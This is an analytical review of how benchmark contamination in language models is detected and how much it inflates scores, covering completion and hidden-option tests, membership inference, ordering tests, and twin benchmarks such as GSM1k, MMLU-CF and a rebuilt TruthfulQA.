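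In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave seven open-weight models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each of 500 public competition math problems and had them continue the text. Anand scored each continuation with ROUGE-L, calculated here as the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the continuation and the missing text, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the missing text. A score of 0.75 or more counted as a sign of memorization. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given 60% of each problem, it reached that score on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight missing words but only 5.5% of those with at least 25.

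As a control, Anand used problems from the 2026 AIME, an American school contest held after all seven models were released. When given 80% of a problem, the models still reproduced the rest exactly in 6.2% of cases, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". They never reproduced the rest exactly when given only 40% or 60%.

Some of the flags seem to reflect memory. When Anand counted only problems that a model completed well but models from other families did not, 11.4% remained for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and under 2% for each of the five models outside its family. This correction would also remove problems that every family had memorized. Such problems may be common, since developers' training data overlap so much.

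The completion test can also miss exposure. Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the same 500 problems exactly. DeepSeek trained that model further, and the resulting model completed only 2.6% exactly in Anand's test. It may still benefit from having seen the problems even though it can no longer reproduce their wording, but nobody has shown this. Commercial assistants often don't continue the text at all. For *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, researchers gave three leading models the first 35% of long questions. The models usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation, and naming the exam and year made no clear difference.

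### Guessing a hidden option

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, hid one wrong option of an MMLU question, showed the model the question and the other three options, and asked for the missing one. They hid a wrong option because a capable model can work out the right one, while a question has many possible wrong answers. They also removed questions whose options were closely related. GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option exactly in 57% of cases and ChatGPT in 52%. After they trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose to nearly 100%. This shows that exposure to the questions raises the rate, but not how often a model would succeed without having seen them.

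*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* repeated the test in 2026 with six models and 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. It added a task in which the model fills in the question's longest content word. A question counted as contaminated if the model's reply overlapped with the hidden option by at least half of the words, or if it got the missing word exactly right.

| Model | Flagged by either task | Missing word, exact | Hidden option, at least half | Hidden option, exact |
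|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 62.1% | 37.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.6% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 15.0% |
| Average | 72.5% | 47.4% | 45.8% | 14.2% |

The study concludes that the models have memorized the vast majority of these questions, because 72.5% is far above a random baseline of 5%. A model that wrote arbitrary words would almost never reach that rate, but a model could reach it partly by inferring answers. If three options read "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", the fourth is obvious. If one option is "an increase in the money supply", a model that guesses "a decrease in the money supply" matches four of the six words in any option with the same ending. The study describes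 no filter for such questions. Missing words can be even easier to infer. Most people could complete "What is the ____ formula for water?", and for five of the six models the missing word produced more flags than the hidden option did. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly in only 14.2% of cases on average, though these cases are harder to explain by inference.

DeepSeek-R1's results look like a measurement fault. The model never reproduced an option or a word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and if the scoring program compared that reasoning with the hidden option, it would find many shared words and no exact matches. The study's explanation is instead that R1 stored the gist of MMLU without the wording. In another part of the study, R1 answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better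 than guessing. Cutting off the reasoning before the answer would also explain that low accuracy.

A proper baseline is the rate at which the same model passes the test on questions it cannot have seen. Call this rate g, and suppose that a model always passes on memorized questions, which make up a share m. The share of flagged questions is then r = m + (1 − m) × g, so

m = (r − g) / (1 − g)

With r at 72.5%, a g of 5% implies that 71% of the questions are memorized. That share falls to 45% if g is 50% and to 8% if g is 70%. The study did not measure g, so its result is compatible with any share from 8% to 71%.

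Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, ran the test on new questions that AI models had written from textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed a small share of the hidden options, but substantially more on three public benchmarks, including the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. So memory probably explains part of their success on the public questions. However, the new questions were hard, multi-step problems, whose wrong options may be less predictable, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, which gives a model more examples to extrapolate from.

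### Rewording the questions

If a model relies on the wording of a question, its accuracy should fall when the question is reworded but its content stays the same. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* used GPT-4o to rewrite about 100 MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. One version paraphrased the question, and the other described the key people or things without naming them. Average accuracy across the six models tested reportedly fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, drops of 5.1 and 7.0 points.

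These figures are inconsistent. Accuracy on the original questions averages 66.0% by subject, which differs from the average by model, although both should cover the same answers. In the results by model, every accuracy corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 96, except the original scores of GPT-4o (58.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (52.9%). The subject totals imply that these two models averaged about 69% on the original questions. If those totals are right, the actual drops are about 9.5 and 11.5 points, and GPT-4o, which seemed to lose nothing from rewording, probably lost accuracy too.

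Even a large drop is evidence of memory only if the reworded question is as hard as the original. An indirect description adds a step, because the model must first work out who or what the question is about. A rewrite may also lose a detail the answer depends on, especially in law. Professional law and moral scenarios had the largest drops, 19.8 points each. The study attributes these drops to exposure, but neither subject is among the 15 its own web search found most exposed. That search flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. It flagged 13.8% of the 513 questions.

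### Membership inference from token probabilities

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used method called Min-K% Prob. It starts from the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The tester runs the text through the model, records the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and keeps the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The score is the average of their logarithms:

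Min-K% = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over the selected tokens, and E is the number of them. For a question of 40 tokens and k = 20, the tester averages the eight lowest values. A score above some threshold counts as a sign that the text was in the training data.

Researchers judge such methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a comparison in which Min-K% scored between about 50% and 58% on Wikipedia articles, web pages and medical papers, and 74% to 83% on computer code from GitHub.

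High scores on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, can be misleading because the texts from inside and outside the training data may differ in other ways. If the outside texts are all newer, for instance, a program can sort them by the dates they mention. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier results on this point. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference performs close to chance on pretraining data, and Das and colleagues beat the best published methods on nine evaluation datasets without querying the model.

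Roy and colleagues found another source of false success in their own work. They gave seven models prompts about the same dates and tested whether scores from five membership-inference methods could identify which models had a given date in their training data. The AUC was as high as 0.99. But some models give higher scores than others regardless of the prompt, and when the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537. Their revised paper withdraws the main conclusion of its first version, which had reported large gains from filtering out predictions that such scores marked as memorized.

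Other researchers have proposed new formulas in response. Min-K%++ adjusts each token's log probability for how probable the alternatives were. *Gap-K%* (2026) measures how much less probable the actual token was than the model's top prediction. In the free-energy comparison, Min-K%++ improved on Min-K% by less than three points on Wikipedia, web pages and medical papers. A single passage among trillions of tokens probably changes a model too little for any such formula to detect reliably. Exam questions that appear on hundreds of pages may leave a stronger trace, so near-chance results on ordinary text do not prove that the method fails on MMLU.

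### The published order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) controls the rate of false alarms by testing a whole file of questions at once. If a benchmark's creators shuffled its questions before publication, the published order is one of many equally likely orders. A model that has never seen the file should not tend to assign that order a higher probability than the others. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and would then assign the published order a higher probability. The difficulty of the questions and the skill of the model don't affect the comparison, since every order contains the same questions.

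In the basic version, the tester joins all the questions into one long text and computes its probability under the model, then does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

Suppose the model assigns a higher probability to 3 of 99 shuffles than to the published order. Then p = (1 + 3)/(1 + 99) = 0.04, so the published order would rank this high only 4% of the time if the model had never seen the file. The 1 in the numerator counts the published order itself, so p can never be zero.

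A p-value of one in a billion would require a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into blocks, 50 in most of their tests, and shuffle the questions within each block. For block i they compute

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

and use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. The statistic is t = s̄ / (σ/√r), where s̄ is the average, σ the standard deviation and r the number of blocks. This version can produce very small p-values from a few dozen shuffles per block.

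To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text with ten test sets inserted. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, it began to detect sets at about four copies.

MMLU was a harder case because its questions are not always in random order. Oren and colleagues therefore ran the test on two models that could not have seen MMLU, GPT-2 because it is older and BioMedLM because it had trained only on medical papers. They dropped the 14 subject files on which either model appeared contaminated and combined the p-values of the other 43 with Fisher's method, which sums −2 × ln p over the files. The combined p-value was 0.014 for Llama 2 7B, 0.011 for Mistral 7B and 0.362 for Pythia-1.4B. They treat the low values for Llama 2 and Mistral as suggestive, not as proof,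 because the filtering is only approximate and the files are not independent.

Others have been less careful about assuming that examples are in random order. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports contamination on datasets including XQuAD in almost all of the open models it tested with about 7 billion parameters. But XQuAD lists several questions about the same paragraph in a row, and a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it was never trained on the file.

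The ordering test also misses most of the ways a model could have seen MMLU questions. It detects copies of the file, but not single questions posted on forums or the practice exams that the compilers took questions from. It needs token probabilities for long inputs, which commercial providers rarely reveal.

Benchmark authors can make copies of a file easier to detect by adding a *canary string*, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can then search their data for the code and remove every document that contains it. If a model can still reproduce the code, its training data included some document with the code, because the model could not have guessed a long random string. That document may have mentioned the code without including any test questions. If a model can't reproduce the code, the questions may still have been in its training data, since people who copy them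 to other sites usually leave the code out.

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) combined Min-K%, the ordering test and option-guessing to find pairs of models and benchmarks (including MMLU) to treat as uncontaminated. Passing all three is better evidence than passing one, but a model that learned the answers from a textbook could pass them all.

### MMLU-CF and the difficulty of new questions

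A more direct approach is to replace the questions and see how far the score falls. Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft did this with MMLU-CF, where CF stands for "contamination-free". They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites, filtered them and kept 20,000, half of them public and half secret. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the secret questions, with five worked examples in each prompt.

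The researchers rephrased the questions, shuffled the options, and in about half of the cases replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They measured GPT-4o's accuracy after each change, so the 14.6-point drop can be broken down by change.

| Step | GPT-4o's accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU | 88.0% | |
| New questions, unchanged | 79.8% | −8.2 |
| Rephrased | 78.6% | −1.2 |
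| Options shuffled | 77.9% | −0.7 |
| "None of the other choices" added | 73.4% | −4.5 |

More than half of the fall in scores happened before any rewriting, and the new questions were harder by design. Zhao and colleagues thought MMLU had become too easy, with nearly a third of its questions below level 4 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 9. They had GPT-4o rate the new questions on the same scale and sampled them around level 6. The last change also makes a question harder for anyone, because one can no longer pick the best of four definite answers. Rephrasing and shuffling account for the remaining 1.9 points, and neither should matter much to someone who knows the subject.

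These 1.9 points concern the new questions, so they don't estimate inflation on MMLU either. Zhao and colleagues also applied the three changes to MMLU and found a larger drop than on their own questions. This is better evidence of familiarity, because only the questions differed. But adding "None of the other choices" may lower scores more on easy questions, where a model could previously recognise the right answer at once, so some of the extra drop may have nothing to do with memory.

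The name "contamination-free" is also an overstatement. The questions came from public websites, so the training data may contain the same questions in different words. GPT-4o's score of 73.4% may therefore be higher than its accuracy on new claims of the same difficulty. The secret half will become more useful over time. In 2024 GPT-4o scored the same on both halves, so if later models do better on the public half, the likely reason is familiarity with its questions.

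### Why signs of exposure do not measure inflation

Let e be the share of questions that a model has seen. Inflation then depends on how much difference seeing them made:

inflation = e × (accuracy on the seen questions − accuracy the model would have had on them otherwise)

The methods for detecting exposure try to estimate e, the share of the test a model has seen. Suppose a model has seen 72.5% of a test and gets 95% of those questions right, but would have got 85% right without having seen them. Exposure then inflates its score by 7.25 points. If the model has seen only 13.8% of the test and gets 95% of those questions right, but would otherwise have got 40%, the inflation is about 7.6 points. A fivefold difference in exposure can therefore produce nearly the same inflation. If a model would have answered 98% of the test correctly without any exposure, inflation cannot exceed 2 points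 even if it has memorized the whole test.

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for questions from six benchmarks and compared models' accuracy on the questions it found with their accuracy on the rest. Models generally did much better on the questions found online in ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On MMLU, accuracy differed little between the two groups. The comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure, because the questions that people copy most often may be easier or harder than the others.

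*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* estimates inflation on MMLU at about 4 points overall. It multiplies accuracy by the share of questions its web search flagged and by a fixed factor of 0.4, which for the whole sample gives 0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04. The calculation doesn't compare the six models' answers on exposed and unexposed questions, so the figure is largely a rescaled exposure rate.

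Another approach is to suppress recall during the test. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) make small changes to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, chosen with the help of a second model that has seen less of the benchmark. They report that this removes most of the effect of contamination with little loss on clean questions. If it removed only recall, the fall in accuracy would show how much recall had inflated the score. But the method requires open weights and a cleaner reference model, and checking that it preserves real ability requires unseen questions as hard as the originals.

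## GSM8k and GSM1k: public and newly written arithmetic problems

A *twin test* supplies unseen questions that are meant to be as hard as the originals. Researchers write new questions to match an older public set in style and difficulty, give both sets to the same model and compare its accuracy. They don't need access to the training data, but they do need the two sets to be equally hard, because

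drop in accuracy = inflation + drop that a model with no exposure would show

The second term can easily amount to a few points, and so can the inflation.

The best-known twin test concerns GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' accuracy on GSM8k with their accuracy on GSM1k, 1,205 new problems that the data company Scale AI paid people to write. The results are now dated because they cover models from 2024 and earlier, and by June 2024 the top models already scored above 95% on GSM8k.

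### Matching the two sets

In a typical GSM8k problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. To create GSM1k, Scale AI showed annotators three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and they wrote a new one that took as many. The company banned them from using chatbots, since a model might have reproduced problems from its training data. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the company discarded about a third of the 2,108 drafts because the answers differed. After a further audit, the researchers dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

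As one check of how well GSM1k matches GSM8k, Zhang and colleagues asked nineteen annotators to pick out the one GSM1k problem in groups of five. The annotators succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% by chance. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so they may have been guessing. This shows that the problems look alike, but not that they are equally hard.

In another check, 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This suggests that the new problems are slightly easier, but people's speeds varied so much that the new problems could also be slightly harder. The difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.39 if we treat the two rounds as independent.

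The researchers also tested two models trained on text from before GSM8k, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL. Each scored about the same on both sets, but the GPT-2 XL result is nearly worthless as a check because the model solved less than 1% of either set. Pythia-12B, which also trained on text from before GSM8k, solved 3.6% of the old problems and 2.5% of the new ones, and 4.9% and 3.0% with a different prompt. These scores may depend on a handful of very easy problems, so they are a poor measure of how hard the sets are for a strong model. Still, a model can evidently score one or two points lower on the new problems without having seen the old ones in training.

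### Which models lost accuracy

The standard prompt contained five solved problems from GSM8k's training portion. Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt with example problems from elsewhere and a different answer format. The table shows some of the results. The first three columns of figures are for the standard prompt. A negative drop means that the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop with the other prompt |
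|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
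| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, as did many Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing.

The drop for a single model has a standard error of one to two points, and many drops changed considerably with the prompt. The pattern across model families is more reliable than any one model's drop, since Zhang and colleagues found roughly the same families affected with both prompts.

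Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2's GSM8k score was perhaps six points too high, but most of it reflected real ability.

### How probable the models found the public problems

To test whether memorization explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each open-weight model found the text of the GSM8k test set, which is a simple form of membership inference. Their score is

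(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of a problem and c is its number of characters. Dividing by characters makes the scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

Models that assigned the problems higher probability tended to show larger drops. The paper measures this with Spearman's coefficient, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Its abstract gives the squared coefficient as 0.36, which would make the coefficient 0.6, but its analysis gives the coefficient itself as 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. The analysis is probably right, because a coefficient of 0.6 would have that p-value only with about 13 models, and the researchers tested several dozen with open weights. The squared coefficient would then be 0.13, so the ranking by probability would account for only about an eighth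 of the variation in the ranking by drop.

Memorization also explains the results of some individual models poorly. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test set the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models assigned the problems very high probability but showed almost no drop. Their developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8k problems in it, so slight contamination does not always inflate a score.

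Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the GSM8k test problems fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that grades each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about GSM8k solutions. They also suggest that some developers trained on problems very similar to GSM8k's, or saved several versions of a model and released the one with the best GSM8k score. Either practice could raise the GSM8k score without the model seeing a test problem. A twin test such as GSM1k measures the combined effect of leaked problems and these other practices, which a search for leaked text would miss.

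### Better generalization or more careful filtering

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small drops among leading models. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully.

They lean towards the first explanation because they judged Mistral Large to be the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that Mistral filtered the data carefully for its largest model alone. The argument is reasonable, but the data behind it are weak. The drops for Mistral Large and Mistral Medium differ by 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.2, and one of the smallest models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, lost only 0.9 points.

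Strong models would also show smaller drops if they had memorized just as much. If a model can solve a share a of problems it has never seen, and has stored the answers to a random share m of the public ones, the earlier formula for inflation reduces to

drop = m × (1 − a)

Phi-2 solved 50.4% of the new problems and lost 6.3 points, so its m is 6.3/49.6, or about 13%. With the same m, GPT-4o would have lost 0.13 × 7.1 ≈ 0.9 points, less than the standard error of its drop. The twin test therefore can't show whether GPT-4o had memorized less of GSM8k than Phi-2. If the two sets are equally hard, though, it does show that memorization could not have added much to GPT-4o's score.

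Even extensive memorization may add little to a model's score, judging by one model from 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with their reference answers. It reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8k test set this way, compared with 5.1% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, 4.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. This is much better evidence of exposure than completing a half-finished question, because the prompt contains no part of the reproduced problem.

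The study then counts every reproduced problem as wrong, which cuts ERNIE's GSM8k score from 91.2% to 17.2%. This drop would measure inflation only if ERNIE would have failed all of those problems without having seen them. The remaining 17.2 points come from the 19.9% of problems that ERNIE did not reproduce, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the ones it did reproduce. If the two groups are equally hard, a better estimate of inflation is about 5 points. It could be larger, because ERNIE may also have stored problems that it did not reproduce.

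These results favour the first explanation, at least for grade-school arithmetic. Filtering may also have helped, but it was probably still incomplete in 2026, as the hidden-option tests by Islam and colleagues suggest.

Memorizing a test matters more when the model is weak. *CoEval* (2026) trained a model with only half a billion parameters to memorize 200 public questions from SciQ, a set of simple science questions. The model then outranked the much stronger GPT-4o-mini on those questions, but not on 100 new ones of the same kind.

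### Rebuilding TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a public benchmark from 2021, asks about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model can't work that out from first principles the way it can work out how many pages James writes. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote a new set of questions to match those in TruthfulQA's "Misconceptions" category, except the ones its creators had selected because GPT-3 failed to answer them. They call such a set a *retro-holdout* because it serves as a test set that the original creators could have held back.

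They wrote the new questions without language models and revised them until the set passed four checks:

- Three models from before TruthfulQA had similar accuracy on both sets.
- A program trained to tell old questions from new ones was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%.
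- The new questions were about as similar in meaning to one another as the old ones were.

Some of the 20 models scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. But GPT-4 scored 1.2 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, but we would expect this contrast if a model can use reasoning in place of memory for arithmetic and not for trivia.

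Exposure to TruthfulQA may not explain the whole gap. TruthfulQA came first and could use the most famous misconceptions, so people who write a second list may have to use less famous ones. Because models know well-documented facts better, they could then do worse on the new questions without having seen the old ones. The check with older models should catch such a difference, but for two of the three its margin of error was more than 7 points. Those models were also much weaker than GPT-4, so they may not have known even the famous misconceptions. Passing a check in this study means only that the researchers found no significant difference, which is more likely with a small sample.

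Haimes and colleagues also compared each model's inflation with how often it had reproduced a hidden wrong option from TruthfulQA in the earlier study by Deng and colleagues. Of the three models, Mistral 7B reproduced the option most often (15% of cases) but had the smallest inflation, while GPT-3.5 reproduced it least often (10%) and had the largest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison doesn't support using the reproduction rate to measure inflation.

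### Private tests and saturation

A twin test loses its value once its questions enter training data. The rebuilt TruthfulQA works only for models with a training cutoff before January 1, 2024, when parts of it went online. Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025. Even before publication, the company had to send the problems to other developers' servers to test their models.

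One might expect a permanently private test to stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such an advantage among 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark *saturated* when the leading models score too close together for it to distinguish them reliably. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

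The index is 1 when the five models score equally and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. The researchers conclude that keeping a benchmark private does not by itself prevent saturation.

But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also measured how saturated each benchmark was at one time, not how quickly it got there. And the number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends on an unusual standard error, which treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86% on 1,000 questions, for example, the saturation index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be 0.0005. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the ordinary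 standard error, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories.

If private tests do saturate as much as public ones, memorization can't be the main reason, because models could not have memorized the private questions. Models may have become better at the subject, or developers may have trained them on similar tasks. Scores on public tests could still be inflated. If memorization added five points to each of the top five scores, the differences between them would stay the same and the index would hardly change.

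### Changing the numbers in a problem

Scale AI spent about $180,000 on GSM1k. A cheaper way to get new questions is to turn old ones into templates and change the numbers. Srivastava and colleagues did this in 2024 for a set of competition problems, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the results suggested substantial contamination even among leading models. Mirzadeh and colleagues applied the method to GSM8k the same year in GSM-Symbolic.

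If James's letters have five pages instead of three, the answer changes from 624 to 1,040. A model that has stored only "624" now fails. A model that has stored the solution steps (multiply the pages by the friends, the letters per week and 52) can still succeed, even if it can't solve an unfamiliar problem. A twin test can detect both kinds of storage because its problems need different steps. Templates have the advantage that the new problem is almost exactly as hard as the old one, as long as the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder.

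Other kinds of task are harder to change without also changing their difficulty. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have been overfitted to the original tasks, but an added requirement can also make a task harder, even for a programmer who has seen neither version.

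### Humanity's First Exam

Models can also fail a variant of a question when memory plays no part. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with a newly written question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

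The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The questions were new, so the models can't have recalled the answers from a public copy of the test, and the way the questions were selected should, if anything, have lowered the scores. So leading models can be highly accurate on questions they have never seen, at least when the questions are easy for people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so most errors had little to do with missing knowledge. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) included an image.

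When a model had to answer all four variants correctly in repeated attempts, the average for the same five models fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Even small error rates make some drop inevitable. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors occur at random, it will answer all four variants correctly twice in a row only 78% of the time, and less often with more attempts. The models did better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families.

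These unreliable families make it harder to detect memorization by altering questions. A model that answers a public question correctly but fails a variant may have memorized the public answer, or it may get that type of question right only some of the time. A tester can distinguish these explanations by also making variants of new questions. If accuracy drops as much between new questions and their variants as it does between public questions and theirs, the drop is not evidence of memorization.

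## Olmo 3: reworded test questions in an open training set

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for test questions instead of writing a twin test. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 for reworded questions as well as exact copies. They then trained models on such questions to see how much the scores would rise.

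### Two programs for the same task

One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3, 4]]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists still to unpack, takes items off the end, and reverses the result. Olmo 3's training data include a function that works through the list from the front and calls itself whenever it reaches an inner list. The two programs share little text, but they do the same task, so a model that has learned to write either one can solve the exercise.

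To find such pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b measures how similar the texts are:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The researchers embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and compared every piece with every question from four benchmarks. For MBPP and CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, they kept the most similar 0.1% of pieces for each problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 of these per problem in each of five datasets, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash had flagged.

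A pair counted as a semantic duplicate if the training text contained the same task as the test problem, a more general task, or the key idea for the solution. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check Flash's judgements. Flash recognised at least 96% of the pairs with the same task. Where the training task was more general, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of any kind of non-duplicate.

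### How common the duplicates are

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. But false positives raise the figures, because a single flagged pair is enough to count a problem as duplicated. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of unrelated pairs and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of 100 unrelated pairs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

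The second check should remove many false alarms. Accidental matches are also much less likely for MBPP, because the closest match was already a duplicate for 90% of its problems. That share was only 28% for CodeForces, so the 76% figure depends more on the judge, Flash. However, Flash flagged none of the 46 hand-labelled CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or only shared a technique.

Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. A model may do better on them partly because they appeared in its training data, as may also happen with trivia questions that have many relevant documents. A tester who doesn't know this will attribute the whole difference in accuracy to difficulty.

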